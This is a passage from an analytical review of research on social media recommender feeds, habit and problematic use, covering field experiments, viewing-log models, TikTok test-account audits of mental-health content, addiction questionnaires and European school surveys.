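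Advertising is a serious alternative explanation, since a clip of a famous actor might make someone want to watch more celebrity videos. To test this, the researchers separated what the app recommended from what people did with the recommendations. If the clips had worked as advertisements, people should have become especially likely to watch celebrity-related videos when the app offered them. Instead, they became more likely to watch almost every type of video, with no clear link to celebrity content. The researchers infer from this that the system had also got better at choosing videos within each category. They also argue that the effects of persuasion or novelty would have faded sooner, though they cannot completely rule out that people became more willing to watch videos in general.

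In another test, they expected the recommender system to change most for people who had been getting a moderate amount of celebrity content, because its predictions about them would be least certain. The estimates follow that pattern, with celebrity recommendations rising by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two middle-to-high groups and hardly changing in the highest, but the differences between the groups are not statistically significant.

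Habit is also harder to rule out than Luo, Yao and Zhang suggest. They argue that a habit would make people repeat their old viewing patterns, whereas here the mix of videos changed. But someone could have formed a habit of staying up late after a week of doing so, even while watching different things. The category figures are daily totals, so if people watch more games and fewer book reviews at 3 a.m. than at lunchtime, extra night-time use would change the daily mix even if the system's estimate of their tastes stayed the same.

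The size of the first week's effect is the most puzzling result. The bonus added at most one short clip to a feed of about 400 videos a day, and in the formal model the system updates after the campaign, but use rose most during the campaign. The system may have adjusted within days. The researchers could not look inside it, so they used its recommendations to infer what it had learned. Random assignment makes it likely that the campaign increased use, but the reason is less certain.

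The experiment recorded only behaviour, and nobody asked the viewers whether they were glad to have stayed up. Luo, Yao and Zhang describe the new feed as a better match for people's tastes. They may be right, but the platform had launched the campaign because it thought too much late-night viewing was unhealthy.

### Reminders, waits and missing feeds

A reminder may work better if it doesn't depend on the recommender. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) tested goal reminders and removal of the newsfeed on Facebook's website. The typical participant visited Facebook 23 times a day for a total of about 21 minutes, often returning little more than a minute after leaving. With the reminders, people spent less time on the site and visited less often. Visits remained less frequent after the reminders stopped, which suggests a change of habit. Removing the newsfeed made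 visits shorter.

The six-second wait in the Danish trial of teenagers had almost the opposite effect, making visits rarer but longer. That makes sense if whether someone opens an app depends on different things from how long they stay. Once the wait is over, the feed is as hard to leave as before. The wait would do little to help someone who opens an app twice a day and stays for an hour each time.

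None of these trials switched off only autoplay or only notifications, so they can't show how much either feature increases use. A trial that did so should record visits as well as total time, because turning off notifications would probably reduce the number of visits, while turning off autoplay would be more likely to shorten them. If researchers turned off both at once, a fall in total time wouldn't show which change caused it.

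### Better matching or weaker control

If ranking adds ten minutes to someone's evening, those could be ten minutes of better videos or ten minutes of failing to stop. Most feed experiments cannot tell these apart because they mainly measure time and activity. Some other measures would do better:

| Measure | If ranking mainly finds better posts | If ranking mainly weakens control |
|---|---|---|
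| Choosing a feed in advance | Most people choose the ranked feed | Some people choose the plain feed, or pay for it |
| Planned and actual time | Both rise | Actual time rises more |
| Ratings given the next day | Higher, including for the last posts seen | Little better, or worse for the last posts seen |
| Voluntary time limits | Cut use by similar amounts on both feeds | Cut use more on the ranked feed |

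The feed people use before an experiment shows what they prefer only if they chose it. Three-quarters of the participants in Gauthier and colleagues' study started on X's ranked feed, but it was the default, and many of them may never have thought about it.

Voluntary limits are probably the best test, because they show which minutes people would rule out in advance. Researchers could randomly assign both the type of feed and access to a limit, which would create four groups. In an invented example, their average daily use might be:

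| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Added by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit available | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Limit available | 37 minutes | 41 minutes | 4 minutes |

Ranking adds ten minutes when people cannot set limits but only four when they can. The six-minute difference is a reasonable estimate of how much ranking worsens their self-control problem. The estimate would be too low if people often overrode their limits, as many did in *Digital Addiction*. The experiment would also need to be large, because random variation in all four groups makes the estimate less precise.

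Wellbeing surveys are less useful for this purpose. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom affect wellbeing enough for a typical experiment to detect. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect, but they could have missed small harms or benefits.

### Short and long tests

Cunningham and colleagues say that companies typically decide whether to launch a feature after testing it for one or two weeks, though they may keep a comparison group for six to twelve months. If habits take weeks to weaken, this initial test will miss part of the effect. When Facebook gave some people a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the service had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the test ended.

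Some effects reverse over time, so a short test can give a misleading result. When YouTube gave lower scores to videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and risen above that of the comparison group. Facebook removed some of its quality rules for a group of users, especially those against clickbait. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

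Even without habit, use may change slowly, because people may take weeks to notice that a feed has got worse and decide that it isn't worth opening. Researchers could test which explanation is right by restoring the ranked feed after several months and telling people about it. People who had left only because the posts were dull should return fairly quickly once they saw better ones. A weakened habit would take longer to rebuild, much as people in *Digital Addiction* continued to use their apps less for weeks after the payments ended.

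## Usage logs, donated data and test accounts

Researchers can also study feeds without changing them. Some companies release logs of what people watched and for how long. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives users the right to request a copy of their history from a platform, which they can then donate to researchers. Researchers can also open test accounts, script what the accounts watch and record what the feed shows next.

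Usage logs can cover thousands of people in detail, but companies decide what to release. Researchers can collect donated histories without a company's help, but only from people willing to share them. Test accounts let researchers vary one behaviour at a time and see how the feed changes, but don't show how a person would react to that feed.

### A habit model fitted to viewing logs

Xu and colleagues looked for Becker and Murphy's habit effect in two public datasets of short-video viewing. One records about a million views by 10,000 volunteers. The other comes from Kuaishou and covers 1,411 users and 3,327 videos in the summer of 2020. The researchers divided each person's viewing into sessions, starting a new one whenever more than an hour passed between videos, and fitted this equation:

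p = aC − ½bC² + wCT

Here p is a score for how much the person liked a video, and C is how long they watched it, on a logarithmic scale. T is a habit stock like the one in the economic models, but it starts from zero in each session. The number a measures how much the first moments of watching add to the score, and b measures how quickly the gains shrink. The last term represents reinforcement. If w is positive, the same watch time goes with a higher score when the person has already been watching.

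The fitted w was positive in both datasets, which Xu and colleagues take as evidence of addiction. They call a/b the "duration of addiction", after which interest gives way to fatigue. This was 6.7 minutes for the volunteers and 4.9 minutes for the Kuaishou users. On a service that mixes text and video, the rise in interest lasted about 30 seconds for text and two to three minutes for video. Logs from the shopping site Taobao showed almost no such pattern.

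The main problem is the score that Xu and colleagues used in place of enjoyment, which logs don't record. They added the predicted chance of a click to the completion rate, which is watch time divided by the length of the video, so watch time is on both sides of the equation. If two people each watch for 20 seconds, one a 20-second video and the other a 40-second video, C is the same for both, but the completion rate is 1 for the first and 0.5 for the second. For a given watch time, the score can differ only because of the video's length or the predicted click. A positive w might just mean that people who had been watching for a while then got shorter videos, or videos that the model expected them to click on.

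The habit stock also loses 90% of its value with each new video, so if watch times are equal, the latest video supplies about nine-tenths of it. (The formula as printed gives that weight to the first video of the session, probably by mistake.) An effect that depends mostly on one video and resets after an hour is very different from the habits in *Digital Addiction*, which lasted for weeks.

The durations describe how soon people have had enough, not how strong their habit is. Each is a value of a/b, the point at which more watching stops raising the score for someone with no habit stock, and a/b doesn't contain w. Xu and colleagues read a/b as time into a session, although C in their equation is time spent on a single video. Even on their reading, 6.7 minutes is close to the length of an ordinary visit. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (2025) cites an average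 TikTok session of 7.86 minutes among users with middling scores on an addiction questionnaire.

The comparisons with other data are also weak. The Taobao logs record which ads people saw and clicked, and these ads have no running time to complete, so the contrast may come from what the logs contain. Xu and colleagues say their durations agree with a 2015 finding that students watched for 5.63 minutes per view, but that study was about recorded lectures.

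They also report that younger users are more prone to addiction. However, their percentages for the three age groups add up to 100, as do those for men and women, so the figures seem to show each group's share of the users with a positive w. Without the size of each age group, they don't show which is most at risk. Reinforcement was strongest among people with 100 to 200 recorded views and weaker among those with more than 300, which would be odd if w measured dependence.

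### Simulating a more varied feed

Xu and colleagues then built AddictSim, a language model that reads the last five videos a person watched and predicts how long they will watch the next one. They trained it by rewarding predictions that scored highly under the habit model, which they fitted first to the average user and then to each individual. On the volunteers' data, its error in predicting a whole session's viewing was 11% lower than with the best standard training method.

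They used AddictSim to test two ways of making a feed more diverse. Both reorder a session's videos to spread exposure more evenly across categories and move less popular videos up. In the simulation, the peak moved from 6.7 minutes to about 2.3, and w went from positive to negative.

This result is a hypothesis to test on people. The same habit model supplied the simulator's training reward and the measure of success, so any flaw in it affects both training and evaluation. An earlier peak could also mean that viewers found the videos duller, and a dull feed might send them to a rival app. Xu and colleagues also suggest that a platform could use the tool for the opposite purpose, timing its content to avoid fatigue and keep adult users for longer.

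### Histories that users donate

TikTok's export file lists the address of every video a user watched and when it started playing. *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations* (Zannettou, Nemes-Nemeth and colleagues, 2023) uses these files from 347 people, covering 9.2 million views between July 2020 and February 2022. It estimates watch time from the gap between the start of one video and the start of the next, and treats any gap of more than 105 seconds as a break.

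The median participant watched about 90 videos, or 27 minutes, a day. Daily use grew the longer people had been on the app. Participants averaged 107 videos and 29 minutes on their first day, more than 200 videos a day after 80 days, and more than 50 minutes a day after 120 days. The increase also appeared among the 26% of participants with at least 120 days of data, so it did not come from light users dropping out of the average.

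Habit formation would produce this pattern, but so would a feed that was learning people's tastes. One detail suggests that better matching isn't the whole explanation. Participants finished about 45% of videos throughout, and that share might have risen if the feed had kept getting better at choosing for them. (Longer videos could have hidden an improvement.)

The growth figures are probably too high for TikTok users in general. Everyone in the sample was still using the app, so it excludes people who had lost interest and left. The researchers also counted only the days when a person opened TikTok, so someone who began using it less often but for longer at a time would appear to be using it more. Although the recruitment ads targeted Americans, about half of the participants were from Africa, perhaps because the payment was worth more there.

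Donated histories can also show how much of a feed is based on the user's earlier activity. *TikTok and the Art of Personalization* (2024) puts this share at 30% to 50% of videos and finds that likes and follows have the most influence, according to the summary in *AutoLike* (2025), a paper on auditing methods. The rest would include popular videos and videos TikTok was trying out. The true share may be higher, because a video can suit a user's taste even when no earlier like or follow explains it.

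Following an account seems to give users little control over their feed. Participants in Zannettou and colleagues' study followed 40 accounts on average at the start and 350 after 120 days, but videos from accounts they followed stayed at about a tenth of what they watched.

In *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025), Yang, Mousavi and colleagues tested whether viewing histories can identify dependent users. They surveyed 1,590 TikTok users and classed 27% as "highly likely addicted", based on a questionnaire or the users' own statement that they were addicted. They then analysed the histories that 107 respondents had donated. Those classed as highly likely addicted spent more time watching and came back more often during the day.

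But a model trained on the usage data was only moderately good at identifying these people, with an F1 score of about 0.55. This score combines the share of flagged people who belong to the group with the share of the group that the model finds, and a perfect model scores 1. If 27% of the donors belonged to the group, as in the survey, flagging everybody would score 0.43. A company could therefore use its logs to find heavy users, but it would wrongly flag many contented ones and miss some who were struggling.

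### Learning from likes

Posting is easier to model than watching because the data include both the reward (the number of likes each post received) and how long the user waited before posting again. In *A computational reward learning account of social media engagement*, Lindström, Bellander and colleagues (2021) analysed over a million posts and found that a reward-learning model described people's posting well.

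Turner, Gunschera and colleagues (2026), in *A computational model of reward learning and habits on social media*, added habit to the reward-learning explanation of posting. They adapted models of how fast laboratory rats press a lever for food and fitted seven versions to the posts of 2,696 Twitter users. In the pure habit version, people keep to roughly the pace of their recent posts, however many likes they get. In the pure reward-learning version, people keep updating how many likes they expect and post sooner when that estimate rises. A mixture of the two fitted best, both in this sample and in a second one for which the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance.

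People who posted more often showed more signs of habit, and in this model habitual posters are less sensitive to likes. This goes against the popular view that heavy users are chasing likes. Younger people and women responded more to likes than older users and men, who were more habitual.

The model treats any steady posting pace as habit, though, so a bakery that announces its specials every Friday would look habitual. Many users also had little reward to learn from, as the median user averaged about one like per post. Ranking could affect posting too, because posts shown to more people usually get more likes, but Turner and colleagues did not test this.

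Most people on video apps mainly watch, and the logs contain no equivalent of a like for each video they enjoyed. A reward-learning model of scrolling would have to infer enjoyment from watch time, so it would have the same problem as Xu and colleagues' preference score.

### What feeds show to test accounts

The best-known test-account studies are about what TikTok shows to unhappy teenagers. In 2023, Amnesty International used test accounts to pose as 13-year-olds and signal an interest in mental health. Within 20 minutes, more than half of the videos in the accounts' feeds were about mental-health struggles, and some romanticised or encouraged suicide.

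Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025) describes a follow-up in France. A researcher ran three accounts by hand for three to four hours each, watching videos about sadness or mental health twice and skipping everything else. Two of the accounts received videos expressing suicidal thoughts within 45 minutes, and all three did within three hours.

Amnesty then ran 12 automated accounts. Some watched only harmless videos for comparison. The others replayed part of a manual account's viewing history, watching each video for as long as the manual account had. After waiting 30 minutes, the researchers collected 201 recommendations for each account without sending TikTok any more signals.

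In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi (2026) used a language model to control 30 new accounts for a week in January 2026. Each account searched for phrases about depression or loneliness on the first day, then scrolled through 40 videos a day. The language model classified each video as about mental health or not, and a script set how long the account stayed on it.

| Test | Accounts | Behaviour | What the feed showed |
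|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International, by hand | 3 | Watched sad or mental-health videos twice and skipped the rest | Up to half sad or depressive after 15 to 20 minutes |
| Amnesty International, automated | 12 | Replayed a history in which 4.9% of videos were sad | Almost 13% sad |
| Jamie and colleagues, engaged | 10 | Stayed 25 seconds longer on mental-health videos | About 45% on mental health |
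| Jamie and colleagues, passive | 10 | Watched everything for 6 to 8 seconds | 16–20% on mental health |
| Jamie and colleagues, avoidant | 10 | Stayed 25 seconds longer on everything else | 11–13% on mental health |

When sad videos made up 7.6% of the replayed history, they made up 16% of the recommendations. Each of these shares comes from two accounts and 402 videos. Some of the 13% may not be a response to viewing, because the manual accounts all received sad videos within five minutes, before they had shown any preference. Videos about self-harm also became more common as the accounts watched more of them, but the feed responded less strongly to these than to sad videos.

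Jamie and colleagues' percentages cover all mental-health videos, including helpful ones. Among accounts that engaged with the topic, those that had searched for help got more supportive than potentially harmful videos, while those that had searched with expressions of distress got the reverse. The "potentially harmful" category is broad. Its largest parts were relentlessly cheerful advice and encouragement to self-diagnose, and suicide and self-harm made up a somewhat smaller share. The labels are also rough, since the language model's judgments of harm had an F1 score of only about 0.65 when compared with a human's.

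The comparison between Jamie and colleagues' groups is more reliable than any single percentage, because the same labelling errors affect all of them. It shows that watch time alone can fill a feed with a sensitive subject. TikTok says it breaks up concentrations of sad content, but Amnesty found no sign of this in its tests. In November 2026 the European Commission made a preliminary finding that TikTok had done too little about such "rabbit holes", which the company disputes, as Dittmer (2026) reports in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*

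### How closely scripts resemble people

Few teenagers would watch every sad video twice and skip everything else for hours, because real viewers get bored, enjoy other videos and get interrupted. The automated accounts, which replayed a history containing fewer sad videos, received a much smaller share of them than the manual accounts did. The share of sad videos therefore depends heavily on the script and is not a reliable estimate of what a typical teenager's feed contains.

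Automated accounts can also understate the effect. Amnesty notes that real users like, save and share videos and follow their creators, which would give TikTok more information about their interests. Piotr Sapiezynski, who analysed the automated tests, told Northeastern University's news site that the accounts had only watched or skipped videos.

The length of the tests may not be a major problem, because ordinary users soon watch as much. Three to four hours is about a week's viewing for the median participant in Zannettou and colleagues' study, and Jamie and colleagues' 40 videos a day is less than half of that participant's daily total. But new accounts have no friends or long history, and a feed may react more slowly once it has years of data about someone.

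Results also go out of date. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier tests and found their results hard to reproduce. In one comparison, watching videos was the only action that made a test account's feed differ more from a control account's, whereas earlier work had found that likes and follows mattered most. TikTok may have changed its system in the meantime, or the website may treat likes differently from the app. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) points out that earlier audits mainly used the website and sets out a way to test the mobile app. Audits cited by Jamie and colleagues also produced conflicting results about age. One found that accounts registered to minors were shown harmful content about as often as adult accounts, and another found that minors' accounts were shown it more often in some settings.

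Evidence from real users supports the general concern. About one in three English secondary-school pupils had seen self-harm content online in the previous month, according to a survey described by Hedrih (2026) in *Feed recommendations are the most common way teens encounter self-harm content*. Most had not looked for it, and it typically appeared in their feeds. *AutoLike* cites a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian eating-disorder centre for young people, 43% of whom said they had received unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. The inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old British girl, found that about 13% of the 16,000 Instagram posts she had viewed in her last six months related to suicide, depression or self-harm. The surveys and the inquest figure cannot show how much of this exposure was a response to earlier viewing, a question the test accounts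 help answer.

Steering a feed away from such content may be harder for a person than for a script. Jamie and colleagues' avoidant accounts moved on from every mental-health video after about seven seconds, which cut their exposure sharply by the second day, though not to zero. In a poll of 1,000 French people aged 13 to 25 that Amnesty commissioned, 69% had tried to avoid toxic content on social media, but only one in five said they had succeeded. The figures aren't directly comparable, because "toxic" covers more than mental health. Still, a person who feels low may well watch to the end a video that the script would always skip.

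## Surveys and clinical measures of problematic use

Researchers usually measure problematic use with short questionnaires that count symptoms of addiction, such as trying to stop watching and failing, or feeling distressed when a phone is out of reach. Viewing logs can't show these symptoms. Estimates of problematic use range from 2% of adult Instagram users to nearly half of European 15- and 16-year-olds. Some of that range reflects real differences between people, but much of it comes from how the questions are worded and how many symptoms a person must have to be counted as a problematic user.

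### The main questionnaires

Most questionnaires draw on six symptoms that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed as common to all addictions. *Relationships between Depression, Fear of Missing Out and Social Media Addiction* applies them to social media. The symptoms are salience (constantly thinking about social media), mood modification (using it to change how one feels), tolerance (needing more of it), withdrawal (feeling bad without it), conflict with other people or duties, and relapse after cutting down.

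The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale has one question for each of six symptoms, scored from 1 to 5, so totals run from 6 to 30. Researchers disagree about the cut-off. *Hooked on virtual social life* treats 19 or more as problematic, while *Life Satisfaction and Instagram Addiction among University Students during the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which used a Polish version about Instagram, cites a cut-off of 24. Reaching 19 takes an average answer just above 3, and reaching 24 takes an average of 4.

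Other scales use questions about particular situations. *Validation of the Instagram Addiction Scale in Greek Youth* describes 15 questions, including how often people prefer the excitement of Instagram to being with close friends, and how often they try to spend less time on it and fail. The question about failing to cut down measures something close to the self-control problem that economists study, but a person could answer "often" to the question about friends and be content.

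The Social Media Disorder Scale, often used in research on teenagers, has nine yes-or-no questions. They cover Griffiths's six symptoms plus lying about one's use, giving up other activities and having serious problems because of social media. In the World Health Organization's European school survey, six or more yes answers count as problematic use. For gaming, the survey uses a similar nine-question scale with a threshold of five.

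ESPAD, a European school survey mainly about alcohol and drugs, has only three questions on social media. In *ESPAD Report 2024*, Molinaro, Benedetti and colleagues (2025) write that these cover time spent, bad feelings when access is restricted and concerns expressed by family. Answering yes to two counts as a high self-perceived risk. The researchers call the questions a non-clinical screening tool, but headlines about the figures tend to omit this.

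### How much the threshold matters

Suppose that 40% of pupils have each symptom, and that having one symptom makes no other more likely. The counting rules would then give these results:

| Rule | Share of pupils who qualify |
|---|---|
| At least two of three symptoms | 35% |
| At least five of nine | 27% |
| At least six of nine | 10% |

Each symptom is equally common in all three rows, so the counting rule alone produces the differences. Real symptoms cluster in the same people, which makes the differences smaller. If the same 40% of pupils had every symptom, all three rules would give 40%.

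### The school surveys

The WHO survey's 2022 wave took in 44 countries and regions, spread over Europe, central Asia and Canada, and questioned nearly 280,000 pupils who were 11, 13 or 15 years old. Boniel-Nissim, Marino and colleagues (2024), in *A focus on adolescent social media use and gaming*, classed 11% as problematic users, up from 7% in 2018. They called this a slight increase, although WHO's press release, *Teens, screens and mental health* (2024), called it a sharp rise.

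ESPAD surveyed 113,882 pupils aged 15 and 16 in 2024. It found that 47% were at high self-perceived risk from social media, up from 38% in 2015 (European Union Drugs Agency, *Key findings from the 2024 European School Survey Project*, 2025).

The Lisbon Council's *Percentage of 15-year-olds who report problematic social media use* gives the WHO survey's results for 15-year-olds, which allow a closer comparison of the two surveys. The lower figure in each range is for boys and the higher for girls.

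| Country | WHO survey, 2022 (six of nine) | ESPAD, 2024 (two of three) |
|---|---|---|
| Romania | 18–28% | 47–58% |
| Ireland | 13–25% | 52–58% |
| Malta | 13–24% | 41–54% |
| Hungary | 3–9% | 25–37% |
| Netherlands | 3–7% | 40–54% |
| Survey average | 8–14% | 42–53% |

A stricter threshold would explain why the WHO figures are lower everywhere, but not why the Netherlands has some of the lowest figures in one survey and average ones in the other. The survey questions probably also affect the results. A teenager whose parents complain about the phone scores a point in ESPAD, so a country with stricter parents could have a higher figure even if its teenagers found it no harder to stop.

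Both surveys suggest that problems are growing, but they differ on whether the increase was larger among girls or boys. In the WHO survey, problematic use rose more among girls between 2018 and 2022. In ESPAD, the figure for boys rose from 30% in 2015 to 41% in 2024, while the figure for girls stayed at 53% or 54%. The surveys cover different age groups and years, which may explain some of the difference.

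More recent local figures are close to the WHO survey's. *Rapportage onderzoek telefoongebruik en mentale gezondheid 2025* (2025), from the regional health service GGD Hart voor Brabant, reports that the share of pupils at raised risk in one Dutch region rose from 9% in 2021 to 12% in 2023. A 2025 survey of 2,690 Catalan students aged 14 to 18 put problematic use at 15.7%, according to Catalan News' *Drug survey highlights concerning trends in social media use* (2026). In that survey, 40% of girls and 30% of boys said they spent over six hours a day on social media, which means many of the heaviest users did not meet the definition of problematic use.

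The largest survey of 2026, conducted by the EU's regular opinion poll, Eurobarometer, did not use an addiction scale. Its interviewers spoke to 26,297 teenagers aged 13 to 18 in March and April, according to the EU Children's Participation Platform's *Eurobarometer survey on teen's screen use and mental health* (2026). The European Commission's *Child safety online* (2026) reports that nearly one in three said social media had made them feel stressed, sad or left out. In *Half of Romanian teenagers say they spend too much time*, Dumitrescu writes that more than a third of Romanian teenagers called their social media use excessive. That share is between the WHO survey's 22% and ESPAD's 53% for Romania.

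The Commission said the poll confirmed a significant impact on young people's health. Tanya Notley, a digital media literacy expert quoted by DW, replied that nothing in it showed a link between social media and mental health. Her objection is reasonable about causation, because teenagers can be wrong about why they feel sad. But their accounts are still some evidence, particularly of experiences they are well placed to notice, such as feeling left out.

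### Enthusiasm counted as a symptom

Some "yes" answers on these scales may reflect keen use rather than problematic use. Ciudad-Fernández, Fournier and colleagues reanalysed answers from 190,335 pupils in the 2017 wave of the WHO survey in *The Social Media Disorder Scale assesses a bidimensional construct*. They classed two symptoms, salience and tolerance, as peripheral and the other seven as core. Pupils with more core symptoms had somewhat more psychological and sleep problems, but the peripheral symptoms had almost no connection with either.

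A pupil with four core symptoms who also thinks about social media a lot and wants more of it counts as a problematic user, while a pupil with five core symptoms and neither of those two does not. *Hooked on virtual social life* reports a similar pattern, with 18.1% of its sample highly preoccupied with social media but only 5% reaching the cut-off. People think a good deal about what they said to friends and what they plan to do with them, and much of that now happens online.

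The statistical evidence for dividing the symptoms into two groups is weaker than the sample size suggests. On a standard index of fit where 1 is perfect, the two-group model scored 0.981 and the single-group model 0.978. An earlier study of 222,532 adolescents, *Cross-national validation of the Social Media Disorder-scale*, found that a single group fitted well. The better argument for separating the symptoms is that only the core ones are associated with other problems, and even that association is weak.

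### Instagram users who believe they are addicted

Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood asked 380 American adults who used Instagram, with an average age of 44, whether they were addicted to it, and compared their answers with their scores on a symptom scale. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted and 5% substantially agreed, but only 2% had symptoms suggesting a risk of addiction.

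They then looked for a source of the belief. Between November 2021 and November 2024, American news outlets ran 4,383 articles containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". These counts show that journalists prefer the word "addiction", but not that the articles influenced what readers believe.

A second study tested how the addiction label affects users. Nautilus' *You're Probably Not Addicted to Social Media* (2025) reports that Anderson and Wood randomly divided 824 daily users into two groups. One group read that their Instagram use might be addictive, in wording from a US Surgeon General's warning, and then answered questions about control and blame. The other group answered the questions first. People who had already read about addiction felt less in control, blamed both themselves and the platform more, and had a stronger wish to cut down.

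The experiment is good evidence that the word affects how people feel immediately afterwards. It did not measure whether they went on to use Instagram more or less. The two reactions could have opposite effects, since feeling powerless might discourage someone from trying to stop, while wanting to cut down might encourage them to try.

The claim that people "overestimate" their addiction depends on the scale being correct. Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, and a lower cut-off would have included more. The people who called themselves addicted also reported more failed attempts to cut back. They may be misusing the clinical term but still be right that they have trouble stopping, which is a large part of dependence.

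Still, the gap between 18% and 2% is a reason to be cautious about any estimate that relies on self-labelling. Yang and colleagues, for instance, counted some TikTok users as addicted solely because they said they were.

### Who scores highest

In the WHO survey, problematic use was most common among 13-year-olds (12%) and least common among 11-year-olds (9%). Overall, it was more common among girls (13%) than boys (9%). Family wealth made little difference to how common problematic use was, but it may affect how badly problematic users fare. Gracia, Fernandez-Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Problematic social media use and adolescent wellbeing*, found that problematic users had lower wellbeing in all 43 countries studied, and that the link was generally stronger among poorer adolescents.

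Boniel-Nissim and colleagues also describe an analysis of the 2018 data that separated problematic users from "intense" ones, who were in contact with people online almost all day but had fewer than six symptoms. Problematic users had the worst mental and social wellbeing and the highest substance use. Intense users had the most support from friends and classmates, although another analysis found that they slept less than moderate users. Pupils who rarely went online had lower wellbeing than moderate users.

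Depression, anxiety and loneliness often accompany high scores. *Instagram Addiction in Italian Young Adults* cites a review of research on adults that linked all three to excessive and passive use, though about a third of the reviewed studies also reported benefits.

Part of this overlap comes from the questionnaires. Someone who scrolls to escape a low mood scores a point for mood modification, so depression can raise the score directly. Attention deficit hyperactivity disorder may also raise it, because impulsiveness and trouble sticking to a plan would make failed attempts to cut down on any absorbing pastime more likely. A high score in a person with either condition may reflect the condition as much as the app.

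### Addictive use and suicidal behaviour

*Addictive Screen Use Trajectories and Suicidal Behaviors, Suicidal Ideation, and Mental Health* (Xiao, Meng, Brown and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent study to follow young people over time. It examined 4,285 American children from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development Study, who were about 10 years old when it began. The children answered questions about addictive use of social media, phones and video games two, three and four years later, and a statistical model grouped them by how their scores changed.

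For social media, the model produced three groups, with low, increasing and high-peaking scores. The increasing group contained 31.3% of the children. Their scores rose over time, but they were not necessarily addicted.

After adjustment for other characteristics, the risk of suicidal behaviour was 2.14 times as high in the increasing group as in the low group (plausible range 1.61 to 2.85), and 2.39 times as high in the high-peaking group (1.66 to 3.43). As a hypothetical example, if 5 in 100 children in the low group showed such behaviour, about 11 in 100 in the increasing group would.

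Differences in everyday symptoms were smaller. Children with high addictive use of video games scored 2.03 points higher than those with low addictive use on symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, and children with increasing addictive use of social media scored 1.05 points higher on behaviour problems. One standard deviation on this scale is 10 points, so these gaps are about 0.2 and 0.1 standard deviations.

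Total screen time at the start of the study, when the children were about 10, did not predict any of the outcomes. This led to headlines saying that addiction matters rather than hours, but many 10-year-olds have no social media accounts, and the children's hours at 13 could matter more. Other analyses of the same cohort found links with screen time. *Screen time and mental health* reports that more screen time preceded symptoms of depression and conduct problems, and *Adolescent screen time, anxiety/depression, and alcohol/e-cigarette use* links social media use with depression, especially among heavy users, but not with anxiety.

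The sample is also a fraction of the original cohort, which had 11,875 children according to *Social epidemiology of early adolescent problematic screen use in the United States*. Scimex's *Addictive screen use, not screen time, linked to worse mental health* lists the National Institute of Mental Health and Google among Xiao's funders.

### Which comes first

Addictive use could cause distress by keeping a child awake or exposing them to cruel comparisons. Distress could equally cause addictive use, if a child who can't sleep reaches for the phone. The two might reinforce each other, and something else, such as bullying or parents divorcing, might cause both.

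Xiao and colleagues' design does not separate these possibilities well. They grouped the children using answers up to the fourth year, which was also the last year of data. A child who became depressed in the third year and then began to depend on the phone would be placed in the increasing group, and the depression would look like a consequence of the phone use. Statistical adjustment can remove the influence only of factors the researchers measured, so an unrecorded event, such as the end of a friendship, could still distort the results.

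A better study would measure each child's use and mood many times and check whether one rises above that child's own average before the other does. Even then, another event might have caused both changes.

Randomised trials can show whether use affects mood, but only for the people and services they cover. Adults who were paid to leave Facebook felt slightly better, so use does affect mood to some extent. The trials did not include 13-year-olds and were not designed to detect effects on suicidal behaviour. Which problem came first may matter less to a doctor or parent initially, since a child who is distressed by being unable to stop needs attention either way.

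### The word "addiction"

Clinicians draw different conclusions from the lack of a formal diagnosis. Natalia Martín-María, a psychologist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), sees Anderson and Wood's results as a reason to stop using the word "addiction". If most people who overuse Instagram have a habit, addiction treatment may do little for them, and turning off notifications or putting the phone out of sight might help more. She also notes that the sample was middle-aged and says the study should be repeated with people aged 12 to 30.

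Esther Rincón, a psychology and technology researcher who commented on the same study, agrees that habit and addiction differ but thinks some people do become addicted. Checking a feed every night in bed is a habit. If missing it one night leaves the person irritable and restless, she sees a sign of need. She describes serious cases among children, with school failure and family conflict, and says that clinicians lack agreed criteria for diagnosing them. Patients usually come in for anxiety, depression or a drug problem, rarely for Instagram addiction, and the compulsive use emerges later.

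That last observation could mean either that self-labelling misses serious cases, since people often fail to recognise their own addictions, or that the scrolling is mostly a symptom of the other illness.

The absence of a diagnosis is weak evidence that the condition doesn't exist, because diagnostic manuals change slowly and gambling disorder was once controversial too. But "addiction" implies an illness, which a nine-question survey can't establish. "Problematic use" fits the survey evidence better, as long as nobody reads it as a diagnosis under another name. "Addiction" is easier to defend for the small group of people who continue despite serious harm.

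### Tracing a score to the feed

Even a perfect scale of problematic use would not show that a recommender system caused it. The WHO survey's definition of social media includes instant messaging apps, so a girl who can't stop checking a group chat counts as a problematic user even though no algorithm chose the messages. Xiao and colleagues found similar risks with addictive use of phones and video games, many of which have no ranked feed.

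Trends over time don't isolate the effect of ranking either. Problematic use rose while short-video feeds were spreading, but the pandemic also kept teenagers at home during that period. Between 2018 and 2022, problematic use increased most in Romania, did not change in Finland or Norway, and fell among Spanish boys, although teenagers in all these countries could use the same big platforms. *Global change in adolescent social media use (2018–2022)* (2025), a study of 28 countries, found that the change varied with national conditions such as income inequality and the strictness of pandemic rules. Recommenders might still contribute by having a stronger effect where teenagers have fewer other things to do, but country averages can't show that.

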